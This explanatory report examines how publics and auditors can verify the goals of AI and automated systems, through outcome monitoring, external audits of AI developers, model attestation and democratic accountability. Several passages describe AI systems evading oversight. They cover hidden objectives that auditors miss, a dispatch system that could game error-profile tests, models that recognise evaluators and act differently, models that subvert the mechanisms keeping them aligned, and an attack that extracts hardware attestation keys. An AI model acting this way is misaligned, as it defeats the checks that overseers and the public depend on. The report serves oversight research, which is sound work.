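A small pilot can miss a bias or suggest one that isn't there. Suppose a trial covers 800 honest men and 800 honest women, and the system wrongly flags 10% of the men and 13% of the women. If the system treated both sexes alike, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. Officials would have to decide in advance whether to stop on such evidence. They would also need to investigate some unflagged applicants to find fraud that the system missed.

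In response to a public records request, the city released several versions of Smart Check and data on how the system had evaluated real applicants, so journalists could examine the failure themselves. Amsterdam had little to gain from secrecy once it had dropped the project. A company that still hoped to sell the system might have disclosed less.

### What a pattern of errors can reveal

The hospital algorithm's mistakes mostly harmed one group. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, suggest using such patterns to detect when a decision-maker is serving its own interests. In their account, the companies and agencies that build or use decision algorithms are agents of the public, and may put their own benefit first and keep the algorithm secret to hide it.

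Cofone and Strandburg use the term "error profile" for a system's rates of false positives and false negatives, and whether these rates differ between social groups. For example, an insurer that saves money on every refusal might tolerate an algorithm that wrongly rejects many valid claims but rarely pays an invalid one. The algorithm could still be accurate overall, because most claims are straightforward, even though nearly all its errors benefit the insurer.

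Under their proposal, a decision-maker would be presumed to owe more disclosure if there were a large imbalance between the two kinds of error, or a large difference in accuracy between groups. The decision-maker could rebut that presumption with a good reason. An ambulance service, for instance, should accept many unnecessary journeys to avoid missing one heart attack. The public could see the error rates while only regulators saw the code. The proposal suits opaque systems because it doesn't require an explanation of how the algorithm works.

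Cofone and Strandburg are concerned with people's motives, but a city could interpret its dispatch system's errors in a similar way. Suppose the system now grades calls by urgency, and hospital records later show which patients were in danger. The city finds that the system wrongly marked 2% of urgent calls as non-urgent in districts near an ambulance station and 6% in distant ones. The city would expect this gap if the system were downgrading patients who are hard to reach to protect its response times, but not if it were simply misunderstanding callers.

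The city should then look for innocent explanations. For example, more callers in the distant districts may speak a language that the system handles badly. The city could test this by comparing callers from near and distant districts who speak the same language. The error profile is valuable because it gives inspectors a suspicion to follow up, and many audit methods need one to start from. It can't show what the system is aiming for, since bias, bad data and a self-serving goal can all produce the same errors. A system that understood the test could also wrongly downgrade some nearby calls to make its errors look evenly spread across districts.

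### What people say they want from a feed

Social media companies seldom ask the public to choose a goal for their ranking algorithms. Twitter, now X, trained its algorithm largely to predict engagement, such as likes, replies and shares. Engagement is a convenient indicator of what users want because the company can record it at no extra cost. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested how well engagement matched what users said they wanted.

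In early 2023, researchers recruited about 800 Twitter users and collected the posts at the top of each person's feed, along with the posts that person would have seen with the newest first and no algorithm choosing among them. They then asked the users about posts from both feeds. The comparison is strong because each user served as their own control, so a difference between the feeds could not come from comparing angry people with calm ones.

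The algorithm amplified emotional posts and posts hostile to political opponents, compared with the chronological feed. Users said such posts made them feel worse about the other side. They also did not prefer the political posts the algorithm chose for them. A company that looked only at engagement would have missed this, since people often reply to things they would rather not have seen.

In the same study, ranking posts by users' stated preferences reduced the anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people fewer views from the other side. Asking people what they want produces a better indicator than counting their clicks, but a public would still have to decide what the feed is for and whether that trade-off is acceptable.

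No public body had set a goal that the feed could be said to have missed, so the results led to nothing like California's freeway ban. The paper also appeared two years after the researchers collected their data, and the company could have changed the algorithm many times in between. But the method requires little from the company because users can share what they see, so a regulator could repeat it every month.

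### Volkswagen and the unexpected test

American regulators used to approve diesel cars mainly by running them on rollers in a laboratory at a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen wrote software that recognised this routine from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. The software kept the emission controls fully working during a test but weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's September 2015 notice of violation.

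Engineers at West Virginia University exposed this fraud while measuring diesel cars' emissions in normal driving. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had paid for the tests and expected the cars to be fairly clean. The engineers put a portable gas analyser in each of three cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens, which had met the standard in the laboratory, exceeded the limit by roughly 5 to 35 times on the road, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it.

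Three cars were enough because the difference was so large and because a car emits exhaust all the time. Testers need enormous mileages to detect a small change in a rare harm. The BMW's result showed that a diesel car could meet the standard on the road and made a faulty analyser an unlikely explanation.

Volkswagen responded in late 2014 with a recall that it said would fix the problem. California's regulators tested repaired cars and found that emissions were still too high. They and the federal agency then said they would not approve the next year's diesel models without an explanation. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted to the software, which was in about 11 million cars worldwide. The company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017. The European Union began adding road tests to its approval process the same year.

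More laboratory tests would have produced more good results. The road test worked because it removed the clues the software relied on, which is the approach that follows from Santos-Grueiro's formula. The engineers could do this without knowing what the clues were, by measuring the cars in the conditions people cared about.

A city could go further than staging calls by having inspectors pick past emergencies at random and ask the patients and hospitals what happened. The dispatch system could not have known which calls they would pick, so it would gain nothing from recognising tests. If it mishandled one call in 100, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one mishandled call. This method only works for harm that somebody can recognise afterwards, and it would come too late to protect the patients in the sample.

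Volkswagen's software was also limited to a fixed set of clues that its programmers had chosen, and none of them revealed that an analyser was in the boot. A more capable system might detect the extra weight or the hose on the exhaust.

### Who kept the records

All five systems had narrow jobs, and people could say fairly precisely what doing them badly meant. They could see that a car should stay out of a construction zone, or that a sicker patient needs more care, without a theory of good government. The decisive evidence also came mostly from people or instruments that the systems did not control.

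| System | Evidence that exposed the fault | What the system would have needed to do to hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's cars on freeways | Incidents that police and other drivers witnessed | Nothing within its power, short of avoiding closed lanes |
| Health algorithm | Diagnoses and laboratory results | Alter hospital records |
| Smart Check | Staff investigations of live applications | Influence what the investigators concluded |
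| Twitter's ranking | Users' answers to questions | Change what users say they want |
| Volkswagen's software | A portable gas analyser | Recognise the analyser |

Some of these defences are weaker than others. An investigator who knows an algorithm has flagged an applicant may look harder for fraud and so find more of it. A feed that people read every day could gradually change what they say they want, even if nobody intends it to. Waymo's cars record most of the details of their own crashes, although the people they hit can also report the crashes.

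Only Volkswagen's software evaded measurement, and human engineers had designed it to do so. Nothing concealed the other systems' faults, so anyone who measured the right thing could find them, though in the hospital case nobody did for years. These successes are therefore good evidence that outcome monitoring can catch mistaken targets and careless design, but much weaker evidence that it can catch a system that pursues a goal of its own and can work out how people will check.

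Giving an AI system broader powers would also reduce the independent evidence about its work. If the same system dispatched ambulances, graded calls and wrote the hospital's notes, a random sample of records from past emergencies would consist mostly of its own accounts of what it did.

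## Outside audits of AI developers

Most of the evidence about a model's aims is on its developer's computers. In Anthropic's auditing game, only the teams that had the model's parameters and training data found its hidden objective. An outside auditor can see such material only if the developer agrees or the law requires it, so the value of an audit depends heavily on the terms the auditor works under.

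Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains. By then the developer's staff may have been using the model for a long time. A misaligned model could do serious harm during that period, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Tests of the final version also can't show whether the developer monitors every internal use of the model.

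Developers had a good deal of influence over the reports too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes individually negotiated contracts that let developers affect the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. Evaluators who published an embarrassing finding might lose access to the next model. The paper estimates the whole specialised workforce at a few hundred people. Even so, outsiders sometimes got useful access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read one unredacted safety document and could then tell the public whether the cuts in the published version were reasonable.

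### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues want AI companies to undergo something closer to a financial audit. Independent experts would use secure access to nonpublic information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and to compare its practices with relevant standards. The proposal covers "frontier" systems, meaning general-purpose ones no more than a year behind the best. It sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) according to how much the auditor has to take on trust.

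| Level | What the auditor can examine | What could still escape the auditor | Length and estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Answers and written reasoning from several versions of a model; a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Some of the model's internals; part of the training data; incident records; staff in several departments | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Months; $1 million or more |
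| AAL-3 | The internals of every model; all training data; any decision or process | Deception that compromises the monitoring tools or involves collusion | Several years; several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs and data centres inspected at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Continuous; several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought both might become possible during 2027 if serious investment began soon.

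An AAL-2 auditor sees only part of the training data, but that may be enough if the auditor chooses which part. The documents that revealed the objective in Anthropic's game made up about one in 10,000 training texts, so a random sample of a million texts would contain roughly 100. A sample chosen by the company might contain none. Auditors at this level assume that what they see is representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

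The levels measure how hard it would be for a company, rather than a model, to deceive the auditor. Even at AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues expect some uncertainty to remain about unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques. If an honest developer opened every file, the auditor could still miss a hidden objective, because the tools for finding such objectives miss many that researchers have planted. The auditor could therefore truthfully certify at the highest level that the company had concealed nothing, and the city would still not know what goals its dispatch system was pursuing.

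Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the company as a whole. An audit that describes a model accurately can still mislead readers about the risk, for example if the company runs a less restricted version internally. It can also go out of date quickly. Suppose auditors approve the dispatch system, and a month later the developer lets it grade calls. The parameters haven't changed, but the approval covered a system without that power. Each audit should therefore list the conditions it depends on, and the approval should lapse when one of them changes. This would improve on a report that stays on a company's website for years, although nobody has agreed how large a change has to be before it matters.

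### What companies promised in late 2026

On 29 September 2026 the White House released an accord on what it calls "super intelligence". The accord calls for AI developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outsiders to assess whether the controls work. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. The accord had no deadlines, but the six companies agreed to some in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

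The pledges are voluntary and set no date for an auditor to finish. Their deadlines are also in an awkward order, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the standards that the auditor would presumably check. The company also writes those standards itself.

The accord also doesn't define who counts as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. She is right about the gap, though she runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter accreditation rules. One company could satisfy the accord with a few weeks of queries and another with a long investigation of its training data, and both could announce that they had hired an external auditor. It would help if each had to state the assurance level its auditor reached.

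On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic they would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge the same day. Researchers call this arrangement an embedded assessment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommended that such assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear route for raising concerns.

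### OpenAI's first embedded assessments

OpenAI named four assessors in November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | Subject |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and attempts to game the training signal |
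| Goodfire | Activity inside models, to monitor and debug training |

Apollo has the broadest questions. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff are to spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the four claims that OpenAI wants Apollo to assess:

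1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests do not elicit subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during OpenAI's internal use.
4. The reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

These claims depend on one another. If the fourth is false, a clean record of internal use is weak evidence for the third, because a model could have attempted subversion without anybody noticing. The fourth claim is especially important now that models are getting better at reasoning without writing anything down. The first claim is useful because an auditor who finds that training rewarded subversion has a warning even if the model has behaved perfectly in every test.

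However, a public would want to know about more than subversion. A dispatch system that had learned to keep crews near the old centre, and did so openly, could pass on all four claims. Somebody would still have to compare its aims with the goal that residents adopted.

### What the assessors may publish

Apollo plans two public reports, one on training incentives and the other on tests, internal use and detectability. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

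The rule for conversations is stricter. Apollo can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. If he is right, this rule applies to some of the most valuable evidence an embedded assessor will get.

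Transluce, a non-profit research lab, faces stricter limits on what it can publish. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks and study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning but can't publish any results about internal-only models, which might do damage before any outsider hears of them. Transluce may give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is outside the company's management, but not to the public.

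Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and it will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If the auditor reports finding no deception, readers need these disclosures to tell how hard it was able to look. For example, if they know that OpenAI refused access to the relevant training data, they can give the finding less weight.

### The dispute over Apollo's access

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He added that OpenAI was disappointed by what he described as an attempt to influence decisions while discussions continued. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026)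 quotes both men.

Both statements could be partly true. Chen's word "initial" suggests that OpenAI might have meant to widen the access later. But its announcement had promised Apollo access, in the first stage, to selected public and unreleased models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and records of flagged behaviour. Access to one part of one model's training might let Apollo assess the first claim for that part, but it would reveal very little about what models have done in internal use. Nightingale, a non-profit AI safety group, concluded in a memo that the access "is insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment".

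Apollo had already said that the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded assessment, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Transluce wrote that its own access was not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz is more generous. He thinks OpenAI chose good assessors when nobody was forcing it to, even though it did not deliver what Altman had promised.

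The talks were still going on in early December, and Apollo may yet get what it needs. But the disagreement is awkward for OpenAI. Faisal reports that the company has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models, and that it offers outside assessors as the alternative. That alternative works only if the company can't announce an assessment and then decide how much of it will take place.

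Embedding assessors at a developer may also distort their test results. In August, Transluce reported that models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be, and tend to answer more cautiously when the user seems to work at an AI company. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones do not. A model might easily mistake an assessor who works on OpenAI's devices in its offices for an employee. The effects were small on average, but assessors should probably run some of their tests while posing as ordinary customers.

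### Anthropic's plan for auditing speed

Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators has a different purpose. Krywko reports that Amodei wrote an essay urging the industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly, and proposed the evaluators as a way to verify that slowdown.

Anthropic would keep the right to redact information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, though it could not redact a finding just for being unfavourable. This is partly reasonable, since details of a company's security would help anyone trying to steal its models. But readers couldn't examine the redacted evidence and would have to trust the evaluators' judgement about it. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves such a right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety".

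The speed of a developer's research is easier to audit than its models' goals, because an evaluator can give successive models the same tasks and compare their scores. Evaluators could therefore confirm that Anthropic had slowed its research without learning anything about what its models are trying to do.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes the law's approach. Companies design their own methods for managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies get powers to verify the companies' claims. The law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois.

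California's SB 53, as passed, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents to the state and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. A developer that used no outside evaluators can meet the last requirement by saying so. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, including a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Ziosi and her co-authors conclude that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

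SB 53 also concentrates on catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A dispatch system that served one district worse than the others without anyone noticing would fall well outside this definition. Brundage and colleagues judge that the Californian and New York laws only partly cover unintended behaviour by AI systems, which includes pursuing the wrong goal.

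They think the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers such behaviour fully. Companies that sign the code must undergo independent external evaluation, including after a model is on the market, unless they can't find qualified evaluators. This exception could matter a great deal while so few people are qualified. Signing is voluntary, but a company that signs is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026.

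### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

An audit does the public little good if the developer ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports that governments, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. It looked for adverse findings that might be credible safety hazards under the developers' own frameworks, and then for the developers' public responses.

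Companies had publicly documented no specific and proportionate response to 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company explicitly attributed to the finding. Governments responded a little more visibly. The researchers documented some effect on policy for 40 of 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

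The 86% may include findings that companies acted on, since a developer may fix a fault quietly, or fix it before publication and never mention who found it. Some of the 154 findings probably did lead to changes. But a public trying to confirm how a system behaves can't count repairs it can't see, and a repair can fail, as California discovered when Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones after an update. Requiring companies to respond publicly to each serious finding, and to let the same evaluator test the repair, would cost little compared with the original evaluation.

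### Proving that the audited model is the one in use

Suppose the city's auditor has thoroughly examined one version of the dispatch system and approved it. The city also needs to know that this version is the one sending out ambulances. The developer might have replaced it with a cheaper model, retrained it, or started sending some calls to another model.

The auditor can start with a cryptographic commitment. A hash function turns the file of parameters into a short number that serves as its fingerprint, which the auditor publishes. Changing a single parameter changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. An inspector can later compute the fingerprint of the file on the developer's server and compare it with the published one. This takes an ordinary computer less than an hour, even for a very large model. But a match only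 shows that the approved file is on the server, and the developer could still answer emergency calls with a different one.

To close this gap, the developer has to connect each answer to the fingerprint. A zero-knowledge proof can do this without revealing the parameters. It proves mathematically that a given output came from running the model with the published fingerprint on a given input. Anyone can check the proof quickly, but producing it takes a lot of computation. zkLLM, a system published in 2024, needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a 13-billion-parameter model, and the leading models are much larger.

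An ambulance can't wait 15 minutes for a proof, but the developer can produce one later. The city could keep its own record of every call and order, and demand proofs for 300 orders picked at random each month. As with the random sample of past emergencies, 300 would probably be enough to catch a substitution affecting one order in 100. At 15 minutes each, the proofs would take 75 hours of computing. The developer would also have to commit in advance to any random numbers the model uses, because otherwise it could rerun the approved model until its output matched the substituted order.

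Hardware attestation is much faster. Some processors contain a secret key and a protected area that the computer's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The processor computes the fingerprint of the program and the model loaded into this area, then signs a statement that they produced a particular answer. The city checks the signature against a certificate from the chip's manufacturer. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried running evaluations inside such protected areas on Nvidia chips, though only with small systems not in production.

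Attestation requires the city to trust the chip's maker, and the developer usually has the chip in its own building. In 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used a device costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, to extract attestation keys from a fully updated Intel machine. Someone with such a key can sign false statements. Attestation therefore protects well against a careless developer or a remote hacker, but less well against a determined developer with physical access. This is why AAL-4 includes unannounced inspections and destructive testing of sample chips.

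An auditor without any of this can still compare behaviour. AAL-2 includes statistical signatures, where the auditor gives the audited and deployed models the same prompts and checks whether their answers follow the same pattern. The stampr-AI project already looks for changes in such patterns through companies' public interfaces. The method is cheap and needs little help from the developer. It would catch a wholesale replacement of the model, but might miss a small change in training that affects behaviour only in rare circumstances, which is the kind somebody planting a hidden objective would make.

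A developer can change a system's behaviour without changing the fingerprint of its parameters, by altering the standing instructions, the filters, the tools or the rules that decide which model receives a request. The commitment would have to cover all of these, and the developer would need a new approval after each change. A related technique, which Brundage and colleagues place at AAL-3, would record how a model was trained, so that an auditor could confirm that the training data they were shown was the data the developer had used. Without such a record, an uncooperative company could leave out the documents that mattered most.

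### Who pays the auditor

Auditors have reason to go easy on a company that hires and pays them. Brundage and colleagues compare this with financial auditing before the 2008 crisis, much of which they say had become rubber-stamping. Making the fee independent of the result is not enough, because the auditor will still want to be hired again. They suggest that the money might instead come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, or an industry-wide levy. They don't choose among these because there is little evidence on which works best, but they want progress by the end of 2026. For AAL-3, they insist that someone other than the company under audit pay.

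Some of the best evidence on outside audits comes from factories in Gujarat, India, which had to hire their own pollution auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a new system on randomly chosen factories. It assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Auditors under the old system regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The new system made their reports more truthful, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of payment. It also relied on rechecking a physical measurement, and nobody can yet recheck a finding about a model's aims so easily.

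Auditors can depend on a developer for more than money. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides how much they can see. Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, told Krywko that giving auditors desks alongside a company's employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the staff would reduce this risk, but each new team would need time to understand a complicated company.

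### When the government is the customer

*Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, argues that a government's own agencies can't credibly check whether the AI systems it uses secretly favour the executive branch. The executive has every reason to look for models that secretly favour a foreign power or the company that built them, but much less reason to look for models that favour the executive itself. In the United States, all the public bodies currently placed to evaluate frontier models are part of the executive branch.

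The executive also has considerable power over the developers. It awards contracts, grants or withholds export licences for the chips they need for training, and enforces competition law. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. Some argue that officials would not need to ask for a loyal model, because companies that depend on a regulator learn to anticipate what it wants. An evaluator who can measure how closely a model follows an administration's preferences can also use those measurements to make the model follow them more closely.

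The Foundation therefore proposes that Congress create an evaluator outside the executive branch's control. It could be part of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies and answers to Congress, or a new body similarly protected from the executive. It would have legal authority to test models used in government, report to Congress and publish what it could. Developers might welcome the evaluator, since a company pressured to plant a loyalty in its model could reply that the evaluator would find it.

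A developer pressured by officials to plant a hidden loyalty in its AI system would currently be bluffing if it replied that an outside evaluator would detect it. Auditors still often miss planted loyalties, especially narrow ones, and the officials could learn this from published research. The evaluator might deter crude attempts, but a developer would need better tools before it could honestly promise detection.

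Making the evaluator answer to Congress also raises objections. If evaluation can be used to shape a model, the evaluator could shape one to suit the congressional majority. When one party controls both branches, the evaluator may also face little pressure to investigate thoroughly. The GAO has some protection from this, because its head serves a single 15-year term. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress cannot give executive powers to an official whom it can remove, which includes the head of the GAO. An evaluator there could report that a model was disloyal, but could not order an agency to stop using it. It would also need access to classified systems, and would have to recruit from the same few hundred specialists as everyone else.

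These are good reasons not to rely on a single evaluator, and at least as good reasons not to leave evaluation to the executive. At AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues call for several independently chosen teams that don't depend on one another. If the mayor's office runs the city's dispatch system, the council could appoint one auditor and the mayor another, with equal access to the parameters and training data. Anyone trying to hide the system's loyalty to the mayor would then have to deceive the council's auditor too. But both auditors could still miss the same thing if they relied on the same tools, or on AI systems from the same developer.

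## Whether citizens themselves must be able to check

Suppose both auditors get full access and good tools, and correctly conclude that the dispatch system pursues the goal residents voted for. Residents learn this from a press release. They have only the auditors' word for it, and a mistaken or dishonest auditor could have issued the same press release. Some political philosophers think that a public in this position isn't really in control, even though the system is working as it should.

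### The publicity requirement

The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, defines power as one-way control, meaning that some people can shape the lives of others who can't do the same to them. His argument has four steps:

1. Using power for good ends doesn't fully justify it. Those who hold it must also keep to limits and proper procedures (legitimacy) and have the right to hold it (authority), which in a democracy comes from the people's authorisation.
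2. Legitimacy and authority both depend on what people can find out. Nobody can enforce a limit without being able to discover whether officials have crossed it, and authorising someone to act in secret resembles consenting to something without knowing what it is.
3. The community must therefore be able to determine whether those with power over it use that power legitimately and with authority. Lazar calls this the publicity requirement.
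4. The community can determine this only if the powerful can explain how they decide, including how they use any computer systems.

Lazar illustrates the second step with a town that lets a computer pick 1,000 litter constables at random and keeps no record of who was picked. If one of them orders you to pick up litter, you can't confirm that they are a real constable. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables any authority.

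Officials must be able to explain the system as a whole in terms that a reasonably competent citizen could use to judge it, but they don't have to explain every decision to everyone.

The second step is the most disputable. One could object that a well-behaved secret state is legitimate even if its citizens don't know it, as a person can be healthy without knowing it. Lazar replies that equality between people depends partly on how they understand their relationship, so those who can't tell whether the powerful treat them as equals don't enjoy equality. Some readers will reject this claim. The point about enforcement is harder to reject, because a limit that nobody can enforce gives little protection if officials stop behaving well.

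Lazar wants explanations of opaque systems to show which rules they apply, what data they learned from, whether they treat similar cases alike, and who authorised them. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated system sent thousands of debt notices to people on benefits. A court case revealed, without anyone having to interpret a neural network, that the system had averaged people's incomes, a rule it should not have applied.

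Lazar also wants to know whether a system decides for the right reasons, and whether small changes in the data would alter its decisions. He thinks explanations of all these kinds are already technically possible. That is plausible for rules, data and authorisation, but too optimistic for the reasons behind an opaque system's choices, since auditors still miss many of the objectives that researchers plant.

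### Reasons that people can reach

A related argument is that officials who apply the law get their authority from the elected lawmaker, so their decisions should serve the lawmaker's ends. Their decisions should also rest on reasons that connect the law to the facts of the case, and the people affected should have access to those reasons. Confirming that an AI system has the right objective would meet only the requirement to serve the lawmaker's ends.

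Suppose the city uses a similar system to decide who gets help with housing costs, and the system refuses an application because people with similar records rarely qualified in the past. This statistical reason doesn't show how the law applies to this applicant. The applicant can't contest it by pointing to a fact the system got wrong, even if the system's aim is exactly what the lawmaker intended.

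The argument is weaker for ambulances, because human dispatchers never gave callers a reason for sending one crew instead of another. How much a public loses depends on whether the system replaces decisions that used to come with reasons, and on whether officials still give reasons of their own after consulting it.

In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk doubts that technical explanations help citizens much. She argues that disclosing a model's workings mainly empowers the experts who can interpret them, and those experts often work for the companies that build such systems. She wants officials to justify a system publicly by explaining why they chose its target, how well developers trained it to meet that target, and who gains and loses from its use.

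Pamuk's best example is the formula that the UK government used to predict school-leavers' grades after the pandemic cancelled their exams. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools did worst. The government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep results in line with past averages. People could see how those choices had produced the pattern, and many protested. The head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant both resigned. Pamuk points out that the formula had broken no law and would have met Lazar's procedural standards, so the public was applying its own idea of fairness.

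Officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were unusually open about an algorithm that helps decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. Researchers who examined it disagreed about whether it was biased, and Pamuk finds that no public process settled the disagreement.

Her proposal gives citizens a real part in judging goals and effects. But people had written the grading formula's rules, so it had no learned objective that could differ from its stated one. Officials in charge of an opaque dispatch system could justify its target and its record without knowing what it had learned to pursue.

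### Trusting experts

One reply is that citizens already depend on experts they can't check. Few passengers could assess an aircraft's safety, and few patients could evaluate a drug trial. Most people would choose a treatment that works better over one that doctors can explain. If the public can accept relying on experts in medicine, it could presumably accept an expert's finding about an AI system's goals.

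Lazar answers that a wise and kind dictator is still a dictator. He also argues that medicine has advantages that many uses of AI lack: researchers can measure whether treatments work, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients mostly want the same thing.

The comparison is weakest on measurement. Passengers can't inspect an engine, but they can see that planes rarely crash, and if an expert approves a bad engine, its failures eventually reveal the mistake. A dispatch system with the wrong objective might produce good results for years, so nobody would discover the auditors' mistake. Independent scientists can also repeat a drug trial, but only people to whom the developer gives access can repeat most audits, and many auditors depend on developers for money or access. The public therefore has less reason to rely on AI auditors' judgement than on aircraft inspectors',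 though the auditors' judgement still has some value.

Human officials are opaque too. Lazar replies that institutions can explain what procedure they followed and what evidence they used without revealing anyone's private motives. The legal scholar Christoph Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that people have thousands of years of experience with other people and very little with language models. But he also observes that voters can't verify that they influenced who governs, let alone a particular decision. Existing democracies therefore don't meet a very high standard of verification either, and it would be unfair to demand perfection only of AI.

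Lazar accepts that officials may sometimes explain a system to the public's representatives instead of directly to the public. For example, a military that uses AI can't publish its methods without helping the enemy, but it can explain them to elected representatives in private. An ambulance service could do the same if publishing the details would help people cheat the system. This is a reasonable compromise as long as voters can replace representatives who do the job badly. It can't work for the vote count, because the count determines who the representatives are.

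### The German voting machines

In Germany's 2005 federal election, 39 districts used electronic voting machines, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2009). The machines stored votes only electronically. In March 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that their use had been unconstitutional, but it did not annul the result. The court's reason was that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election reliably and without special technical knowledge.

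The Interior Ministry had argued that nobody could expect the public to verify every technical detail. The court agreed that some preparatory work can happen out of public view, but not the casting and counting of votes. An on-screen message confirming that the machine has registered a vote isn't enough, and neither is a printed total, which lets people check only that the machine processed as many votes as there were voters.

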